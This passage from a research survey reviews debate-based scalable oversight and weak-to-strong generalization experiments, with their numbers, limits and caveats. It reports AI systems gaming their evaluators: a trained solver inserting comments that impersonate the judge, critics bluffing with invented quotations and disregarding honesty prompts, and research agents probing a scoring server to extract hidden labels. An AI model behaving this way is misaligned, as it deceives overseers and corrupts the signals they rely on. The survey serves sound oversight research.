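Every judge did better by reading the article than by reading a debate about it, even on the hidden-article questions. In the last column, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as able as the debaters. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 slightly or not at all. The good results with hidden articles therefore don't carry over reliably to judges that have all the facts but reason less well than the debaters.

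The test may understate what debate can do. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for the models because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly. Asking the judges to reason step by step before their verdict didn't help and sometimes made them less accurate, perhaps because they then relied less on the debaters' better reasoning.

In open consultancies, where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, judges accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, they rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same with or without an opponent when the judge had all the information, but lower with an opponent when the article was hidden.

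Two equally accurate judges can differ greatly in how useful their verdicts are for training. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it is also right 80% of the time, and so is a judge who accepts 85% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.8). But the first judge gives every answer the same reward, so the model learns nothing about which answers are right.

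### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared open consultancy with a form of debate called proposer-critic debate. In the debate, one model writes a solution and a second model decides whether to agree with it. Both then defend their positions for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution with no critic present. This is a fairer baseline than consultancy with assigned answers because the proposer is defending its own solution.

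The judge could see the whole problem in both formats. The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids and applying it to a new one. The researchers chose them because a program can check the answers.

They scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge who accepts every solution can still have high accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for wrong solutions. The first is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted solutions that were correct and the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted, so it is low if either share is low. The second is calculated the same way for wrong solutions and rejections. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every solution has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5%, because its F1 for wrong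 solutions is zero.

The researchers later published plain accuracy as well, in the comments on their own summary of the work (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*). These are the gains from debate over open consultancy, in percentage points:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 |
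| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 |

The first three pairings improved clearly, although the larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points of macro-F1 when the judge had a simpler prompt. The changes in the last two could easily be due to chance. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 points. The share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed.

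The accuracy figures matter because, as a commenter pointed out, macro-F1 penalizes judges who accept most solutions, even if they are no less accurate. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 50%, but one who accepts 90% at random gets only about 40%. Debate could therefore raise macro-F1 just by making judges accept fewer solutions. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect explains only about one point of the larger Qwen pair's 14-point gain.

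According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, whether the critic helps depends on two conditions. First, the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairings, one critic was slightly worse than its judge and the other was only 0.7 points better. In all five pairings, the model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough.

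Second, the judge has to check the criticism. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, judges did so in 91–100% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge and the smallest Qwen judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge dropped from 61–67% to 25–53%.

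This explanation rests on only five pairings, so it is a plausible hypothesis at best. Both conditions held in all three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The second condition also looks less certain in the later data. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concede that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

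In the successful pairings, the judges' scores also came within three points of the critics', so a developer could have got nearly the same labels by using the critic's verdict directly. That is fine if the critic is honest, but debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume honesty. The same commenter objected that because the critic had no reason to mislead, this was a more elaborate grading system, not a test of adversarial debate.

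**What the comparison leaves out.** A consultant's defence of its own solution can make a judge less accurate than the solution alone would. This shows up in the three mathematics pairings that Elasky and colleagues added later:

| Judge (macro-F1, %) | Solution only | Solution and consultant's defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
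| Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

They count the first two as successes for debate because debate beat the full consultancy. But compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate gained five points with the first judge, made no difference with the second, and lost five points with the third. Debate still shows gains in this comparison on ARC-AGI-2 and on code with the larger Qwen pair.

The two rounds of rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. So one independent criticism seems to be enough for labelling answers, and it takes less compute.

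### Cooperation instead of opposition

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops the adversarial format entirely and borrows from human mediation, in which the parties try to settle a dispute themselves. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the specific premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After up to five turns, a weaker model reads the discussion and answers the question.

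The researchers tested this on 620 cases from three sets of expert-level questions, keeping only those on which exactly one of the two models was right at the start. Averaged over all conditions, judges were right 62.1% of the time after a cooperative discussion and 49.2% after a debate with fixed positions. The advantage depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from a conflict that only confuses weaker ones.

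Simple baselines make these results less impressive. Exactly one of the two answers was right, so a judge who picked at random would score 50%, which means that on average the debates did not help these judges. Reading two independent answers gave 57.0%. Always following the more accurate of the two models would have given 64.6%, which is better than the cooperative format. After discussions between GPT-4o and Claude, judges scored 56.5%, while Claude alone had been right 64.4% of the time.

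The judges also had little to decide, because the advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore mostly measures how often two models acting in good faith persuade each other of the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and warn of "agreement traps", in which both settle on the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues have the debaters argue against each other, which is meant to prevent such false agreement.

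### How success depends on the ability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They then had many models play each other in debate and three other oversight games, and calculated separate ratings for each model as overseer and as opponent.

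In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but hardly more successful debaters. This is encouraging because changes in the debaters don't cancel out the gains from better judging. The pattern held on two other datasets but not on a fourth, where the judges' ratings were also mostly flat.

Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseer was 400 points weaker in general ability. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and 9 to 14% for the other games. Debate scored higher largely because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. By this estimate, a judge 400 points below the debaters would do barely better than guessing.

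A chain of overseers might cross a large capability gap in small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

Suppose an overseer wins half the time against an equally able opponent. If the opponent is 400 Elo points stronger, the overseer wins 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points lowers the chance of success to 6%, because each step succeeds only 24% of the time and both must succeed.

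If the rules of the game give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, a single step across a gap of 1,000 points works 3% of the time. With five steps of 200 points, each overseer is in effect 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so all five steps succeed 25% of the time.

A chain therefore still needs a method that works well between models of nearly equal ability. The calculation also treats the links as independent. If similar training gave all the models the same blind spot, an error could pass along the whole chain, and a failure at one link would make failure at the next more likely.

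### Training the debaters

All the results so far come from models that researchers instructed to debate, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first study to find that such training made judges more accurate. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself about stories the judge could not see. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

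During training, which never used the correct answers, the model's win rate against its other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and judges became four percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but their judge did not become more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted about 70% fewer and mostly repeated itself. The researchers also tested both with a judge that wasn't used in training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), but the correlation for the consultants was much weaker (0.51), apparently because they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

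These debaters argued for assigned answers, so the training could make them better at arguing but not at answering. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the task itself. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters.) One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and another copy criticised the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training, judged whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

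| | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Solver trained without a critic, at its peak | 72.6% |
| Solver trained with a critic, at its peak | 74.7% |
| Solver trained on correct answers, at its peak | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. Without it, the solver learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training, so the critic is more useful than the two-point difference suggests.

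This required limits on length. In early runs without them, the critic wrote more and more and won nearly every debate, because long answers swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but leave little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge. They cite a concurrent experiment in which the solver became more accurate even though the critic was misleading the judge with spurious objections.

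The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began to bluff and invented quotations from the solver. Giving the solver a rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable and almost restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training, even though they added nothing when *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested them on untrained models.

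Some critics were prompted to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this instruction during training, and they ended up disputing solutions as much as the other critics. This is a problem for proposer-critic debate, whose good results depend on critics agreeing when the solution is correct. Rewarding honesty directly is not an easy fix. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, and it improved only slowly. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions with little trouble, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge.

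It is unclear how much the critic's own training contributes. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and criticisms and keeping those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the most effective criticisms had no measurable further effect. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that didn't learn was no better than none. The results may differ because the studies optimized the solver to different degrees. Arcadia Alignment picked the best of at most 20 solutions on a few dozen problems, which may be too little selection to produce solutions that exploit a fixed critic's weaknesses.

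### When a model can stand in for a person

In some plans a weak model is the actual overseer. A developer might well use last year's model to judge this year's, and in RLHF a reward model already makes most of the judgments. Experiments with model judges test such plans directly, provided that the task and the ability gap are realistic.

Debates judged by weaker models are a poor guide to how accurately people would judge. A model judge often knows the answer already, as most of the models did in the October 2026 comparison. It may also share the debaters' blind spots, since the judge and the critic came from the same developer in every pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because they prefer text like their own. In a debate about the baby's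 cough, a small model has probably read the same medical guidelines as the debaters, while the parent hasn't read them but can look at the baby.

Model judges are more useful for finding flaws in the rules of a debate than for showing that the rules will work with people. If a critic wins by inventing quotations, the rules reward invention whenever the judge can't check the quotations, so human judges would need protection against it too. But rules that work with a model judge may still fail with people, who have other weaknesses.

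Training the judge on human verdicts should make it a better substitute for a human judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did this with verdicts from the trials by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, and the judge became more accurate and less overconfident. But the people who gave those verdicts had never seen the trained debaters' arguments. To find out whether tactics that emerge during training would mislead people, researchers would have to show them a sample of the new debates.

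## Weak-to-strong generalization: training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on a weak model's labels, mistakes included, and measured how much the strong model outperformed the weak one. Unlike the weak model in the debate experiments, this weak model got no help before it labeled.

### Three training runs and a ratio

The experiment needs a small model, a large model and a set of questions with known answers:

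1. The researchers train the small model on correct answers to half of the questions. It then labels the other half and gets some of them wrong.
2. They train the large model on those labels. The small model is now the supervisor and the large one the student.
3. They train a second copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

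The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers scores 1.

### What OpenAI found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that had no chat training. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. They used three kinds of task: questions from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense, converted to two-way choices; chess puzzles, in which the model has to find the best move; and reward modeling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

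| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: up to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Intermediate supervisors |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the chat text, ignoring the preferences: 10 to 20 points more |

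Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model in almost every setting. On the language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models.

Reward modeling is the task most relevant to the problem of the untrained rater, because RLHF depends on it. Plain training on the weak model's labels helped little on this task, and Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models. They couldn't explain why the same training worked so much better on the language datasets.

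In chess, students gained least from the weakest supervisors, so the researchers added two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. The smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised the next, which supervised the final student. This raised the PGR, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, the same method helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on reward modeling.

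### Why the student doesn't just copy

Plain training rewards the student for matching each label, right or wrong. With unlimited data, the student should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. The students in these experiments trained on a limited set of examples and saw each example between one and five times, so training ended before they had learned all their supervisors' mistakes.

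The students had learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language datasets, using the correct answers to choose when to stop training would have raised the PGR by 15 points over the end of training. A real developer would not have those answers, so this figure only measures the damage from training too long.

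The confidence loss is meant to limit that damage. A loss is the quantity that training reduces, and the usual loss here measures how far the student's prediction is from the label. Burns and colleagues add a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when it differs from the label, so that the prediction in effect serves as a second label.

Suppose the supervisor labels an answer "wrong" but the student predicts that it is probably right. Plain training pushes the student's probability of "right" towards 0%. If the second label, the student's own answer, counts as much as the supervisor's, the combined loss is lowest at 50%, so training no longer pushes the probability all the way to 0%. When the two labels agree, both push the probability in the same direction. Training therefore moves the student towards the supervisor's label where the student is unsure,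 and does so less where it is confident in a different answer.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. That makes sense, since there is less reason to favor a student's answers over its supervisor's when the student is only a little better. The method also reinforces the student's confident mistakes along with its correct answers.

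Two other findings suggest that the students were drawing on their own knowledge. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. Training on the flawed labels also made the correct answers easier to find inside the model. A linear classifier applied to the model's internal state was 72% accurate before this training and 78% accurate after it, compared with 82% for full training on correct answers.

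### Two ways the experiment may flatter the method

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and people supervising a superhuman model. The first is that imitating the supervisor may become easier. Their student models had no special practice at predicting a smaller model's answers, but a future model will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think. It may learn to predict a rater's approval at least as easily as the correct answer.

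The second is that the students may have already learned the answers in pretraining. Their training data probably included simple science questions much like those in the test, with people's answers. The largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks with only five solved examples in the prompt, so this knowledge wasn't hard to elicit. Nobody has written down superhuman answers for a model to learn from, and knowledge that it worked out for itself may be harder to elicit.

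"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" partly answers the second worry with an experiment in which an old image classifier, AlexNet, supervised newer vision models that had learned from images without any labels. The newer models still did much better than AlexNet. For the first worry, the paper suggests having people supervise the strongest current models on tasks that are much too hard for those people, for example by using third-graders as labellers.

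Another, less discussed difference is that the small model learned its task from correct answers, so its labels passed on some ground truth. The parent who rates the chatbot has had no such training.

### Comparison with sandwiching and amplification

| | Iterated amplification | Cotra's sandwiching plan | The 2022 experiment | Weak-to-strong generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is weak? | A person working alone | People without expertise | People without expertise | A small model |
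| Who gets help? | The person, from copies of the model | The non-experts, from AI | The participants, from a chat assistant | Nobody |
| Does the strong model train? | Yes, on the team's answers | Yes, on the non-experts' feedback | No | Yes, on the small model's labels |
| What is the ceiling? | None in general; correct answers in the toy tasks | A model that experts trained | Estimated or measured human accuracy | The same model trained on ground truth |

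Weak-to-strong generalization most closely resembles Cotra's plan without the help given to the non-experts. Anyone running the full plan would want a control that shows how well the chatbot does when the non-experts train it unaided. Plain weak-to-strong training is that control with a small model in place of the people. An oversight method is worth using only if it does better than this control.

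Scores against the two ceilings also measure different things. Bowman and colleagues' participants closed more than half of the gap to expert accuracy, but their scores measure how well people perform with an assistant, whereas PGR measures what a model has learned. PGR is easy to measure because it requires only an answer key, not experts, but it can't be measured on problems that nobody can answer.

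Amplification and weak-to-strong generalization both train a student model on a teacher's labels, but they differ in whether the teacher is better than the student. In amplification, the teacher is a person working with several copies of the model. Together they answer better than the model alone, so the student improves by imitating them as closely as possible. In weak-to-strong generalization, the teacher remains worse than the student could be, so researchers want to avoid close imitation.

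Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and could reach 80%. Amplification tries to produce labels that are 75% correct and trains the model to copy them. Weak-to-strong training uses labels that are 60% correct and relies on the model to disregard the wrong ones. More training on the same labels therefore helps amplification as long as the labels are more accurate than the model, but it can hurt weak-to-strong training. Amplification can also repeat the process, because a better model gives the person better help. Plain weak-to-strong training doesn't repeat, and although the chess chain does, each new teacher is just the previous student.

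The 2018 and 2021 proposals supplied the problem and much of the test for weak-to-strong generalization, but hardly any of the solution. Burns and colleagues take their problem from these proposals and say that their set-up resembles sandwiching. They also trace the idea of the chain to essays that Christiano wrote around the time of the amplification paper. The mechanism, however, comes from machine-learning research on noisy labels and on students that learn from a teacher model's output, and the confidence loss is closely related to a method from 2004. In 2018, Irving and colleagues expected a model trained on people's answers to improve on them only by removing unsystematic errors, whereas Burns and colleagues hypothesized that pretraining lets a model do better than that.

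### What the student has to bring

If the labels only bring out what a student already has, a student with little pretraining should gain nothing from them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) from two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students began to beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining, and the change was fairly abrupt. Gains also tended to be larger when the student represented concepts as simple directions in its internal state.

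Their mathematical model explains why. It treats both the student and the correct rule as directions in a space with many dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically lies within about a degree of a right angle to the correct one. For rules that are hard in a certain sense, training that starts from a random direction makes no progress, even on correct labels. Pretraining turns the student far enough towards the correct direction for training to work.

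From there, training pulls the student towards the correct rule while the supervisor's bias can push it away. If r is the student's distance from the correct rule, the net pull towards that rule is at least μr² − φr, where μ describes how strongly training corrects errors and φ is a limit on how far the bias can push the student. This lower bound is positive only while r is greater than φ/μ, so the student is sure to improve at first but may stall at a distance that depends on how biased the supervisor is.

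Other theorists have found mathematical models in which students surpass their supervisors without pretraining, so pretraining isn't logically required. For language models, though, the evidence that it matters is fairly convincing. That evidence also makes the worry about leaked answers more serious, because students may succeed on familiar tasks mostly because the tasks are familiar.

**A weakness of PGR.** The formula ignores how good the student was before anyone trained it. Figures from Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, show how much this can matter. They used small models to label general-knowledge questions for larger ones:

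| Average accuracy | OLMo2-1B teaches OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-0.6B teaches Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on a random selection of weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's most confident labels | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Student trained on labels that passed a trust filter | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 81.2% | 87.0% |

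The formula of Burns and colleagues would give the OLMo student a PGR of 0.81 without any training and 0.83 after plain training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure the share of the improvement from training on correct answers that training on weak labels achieves. On that measure, plain training scores 12% and training with the trust filter scores 96%.

PGR can be positive even when training makes the student worse. In the chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors played worse after training than before. Reports of PGR should therefore include the student's score before training.

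### Choosing which labels to trust

The trust filter in the table is a small neural network that estimates the chance that an answer is right from the supervisor's internal state at the end of that answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, applied it to five other sets, and gave the student only the labels with the highest scores. About 98% of those labels were correct. Across eight pairings of supervisor and student, students trained on the filtered labels did better than students trained on correct answers in one pairing and showed no significant difference in five.

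In mathematics the filter made less difference. One supervisor solved only about 4% of the test problems. Its student, Qwen3-8B, went from 18.9% to 26.0% with randomly selected labels, 26.6% with filtered ones and 27.4% with correct answers. The filter also worked less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

This filter is a promising way to tell which of a supervisor's verdicts are wrong, which people in the 2022 experiment couldn't do for their own verdicts. But it needs correct answers to similar questions and access to the supervisor's internal state. If the supervisor is a parent rating medical advice, a developer can't read that state and would have to predict the parent's mistakes from something else.

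### Mistakes that pass from supervisor to student

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* whether it matters that supervisor and student make the same mistakes. Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because two models that are each 90% accurate will agree on 82% of two-option questions even if their errors are unrelated. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance and accounted for the probability each model gave each option.

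Across 12 pairs of models and 15 of the original language tasks, students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after correcting for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so similarity still explains some of the variation in gains, but much less than the uncorrected correlation suggests.

The averages also show that a "weak" supervisor can be more accurate than the student is before training. The untrained students got 75.1% right, and the supervisors, small models already trained on correct answers, got 79.2%. The students reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels and 86.3% after training on correct answers, which gives a PGR of about 0.46.

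Goel and colleagues then looked at questions that either the supervisor or a student trained on correct answers would get right, but not both. The weakly supervised student got 71.9% of the questions that only the student trained on correct answers would get right, which reflects the ability that the labels are supposed to bring out. It got 42.2% of those that only the supervisor got right. Goel and colleagues attribute this second result entirely to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, which seems too strong, since a student will get some two-way choices right by luck. Still, they make a good case that the usual ceiling isn't a true upper limit, because a student that combined its own knowledge with the supervisor's could have reached 89.2%.

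In a comparison of 130 models from different developers, the more capable models made more similar errors. If the trend continues, an older model's labels will be less useful for training a newer, stronger model than the older model's accuracy suggests.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a general version of this point for a simple kind of student. A linear student can represent some patterns and not others. It takes on the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. For a student that simply projects the labels onto the patterns it can represent,

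student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent.

In one of their examples, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Figures like these arise if the supervisor's error has one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the small part of the supervisor's error, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than the supervisor's, if it can represent only the large part.

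A supervisor's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much its student gains. In simulations, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. A limited number of correct labels can show which supervisors are more valuable to the student, but unlabelled data can't, because the same labels and predictions can fit opposite rankings of the supervisors.

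The proof covers linear students and squared error, and Li and Cai leave open how often this happens in practice. If the result carries over to language models even roughly, it is bad news for human supervision. A language model can easily represent a rater's systematic mistakes, such as always giving low ratings to advice to wait. In this theory, a student that can represent all of its teacher's mistakes inherits all of them, which is a mathematical version of the worry about imitation.

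### PGR as a target for AI researchers

Because PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, AI agents can try to increase it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

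The agents' better methods rely heavily on the student. One, with a PGR of 0.93, uses the supervisor's labels as little more than a rough indication of which replies are good. It first searches the student's internal state, without using any labels, for a direction that separates good replies from bad ones. The search doesn't show which end of the direction is good, so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels. It then trains the student on examples selected using both the direction and the labels, and finally rewards the student for giving the same judgment when the order of the two replies being compared is swapped.

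It is unclear how much of the 0.97 PGR could be achieved without an answer key. The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked, and a server used those answers to calculate a PGR for each submission. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which reveals the correct label. Others tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score highest. On coding questions, agents ran the programs and ignored the supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Even agents that did not cheat received far more feedback from the ground truth than weak supervision allows, much as the outer loop of a sandwiching experiment reintroduces expert knowledge.

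The tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. The researchers could adjust settings for the new tasks but could not change the methods themselves.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. It estimates how reliable each of the supervisor's labels is and uses the student's own preference where the label looks doubtful. Methods like this need the student to have clear preferences, and on the production data they were too faint to correct anything. Wen and colleagues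 suspect that they elicited those preferences too crudely. That may be right, but the failure also fits the poor reward-modeling results from 2023.

### Putting help and training back together

Better labels and better generalization can be used together. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, lists eight ways to combine them in Leike (2023), *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. In three, people produce labels with AI help, for instance by judging debates or breaking up tasks, and a strong model then generalizes from those labels. Two apply both methods to the same model, one after the other, in either order. One uses oversight wherever it works and generalization for the remaining tasks. In the last two, one method trains the model and the other checks it.

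Leike also roughly estimates how the work might be divided. The goal would be to supervise models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and another factor of 10 to 100 might come from judging being easier than doing. That leaves a factor of 10 to 100 for scalable oversight. Leike says these are guesses, but they show why neither method has to cover the full factor of 10,000 alone.

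Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested one such combination. It puts the two halves of Cotra's plan back together, with models in every role:

1. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, debate each question for three turns, one for each answer.
2. Four copies of a weaker model, Qwen-7B, train on correct answers with a debate transcript attached to each question. Each copy gets transcripts from a different run of the debates.
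3. The four models label new questions, and the researchers average their predictions.
4. The strong model trains on the averaged labels.

| Dataset | Weak model, no debate | Student, plain labels | Student, debate-assisted labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
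| AnthropicHH (chat preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

The PGR rose from 30–51% with plain labels to 57–76% with debate. These figures make the improvement look larger than it is, because the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is only two to four points of accuracy, so each point adds 26 to 50 points of PGR. On the chat preferences, recovering 70% of the gap meant going from slightly below chance accuracy to about chance.

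It is also unclear how much the debates contributed. Students trained on labels from a single weak model that had read one set of debates scored at most 0.2 points higher than students trained on plain labels. Most of the gain came from averaging four models that had read different debates, and the experiments did not compare these with four models that had read none. Debate did beat consultancy and market-making on all four datasets, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

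Lang and colleagues measure PGR relative to the weak model's accuracy without debate and don't report its accuracy with debate. The student's gain could therefore come from better labels, better generalization, or both. If the assisted labels were already 92.6% accurate on SciQ, the student only copied them. A hybrid experiment should report the accuracy of both the labels and the student.

A weak model can also help a strong one by criticising its answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a large model revised its answers after a smaller model criticised them. This improved the answers on both reasoning and alignment tasks, though poor criticism reduced the benefit.

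### Judging both approaches by the same test

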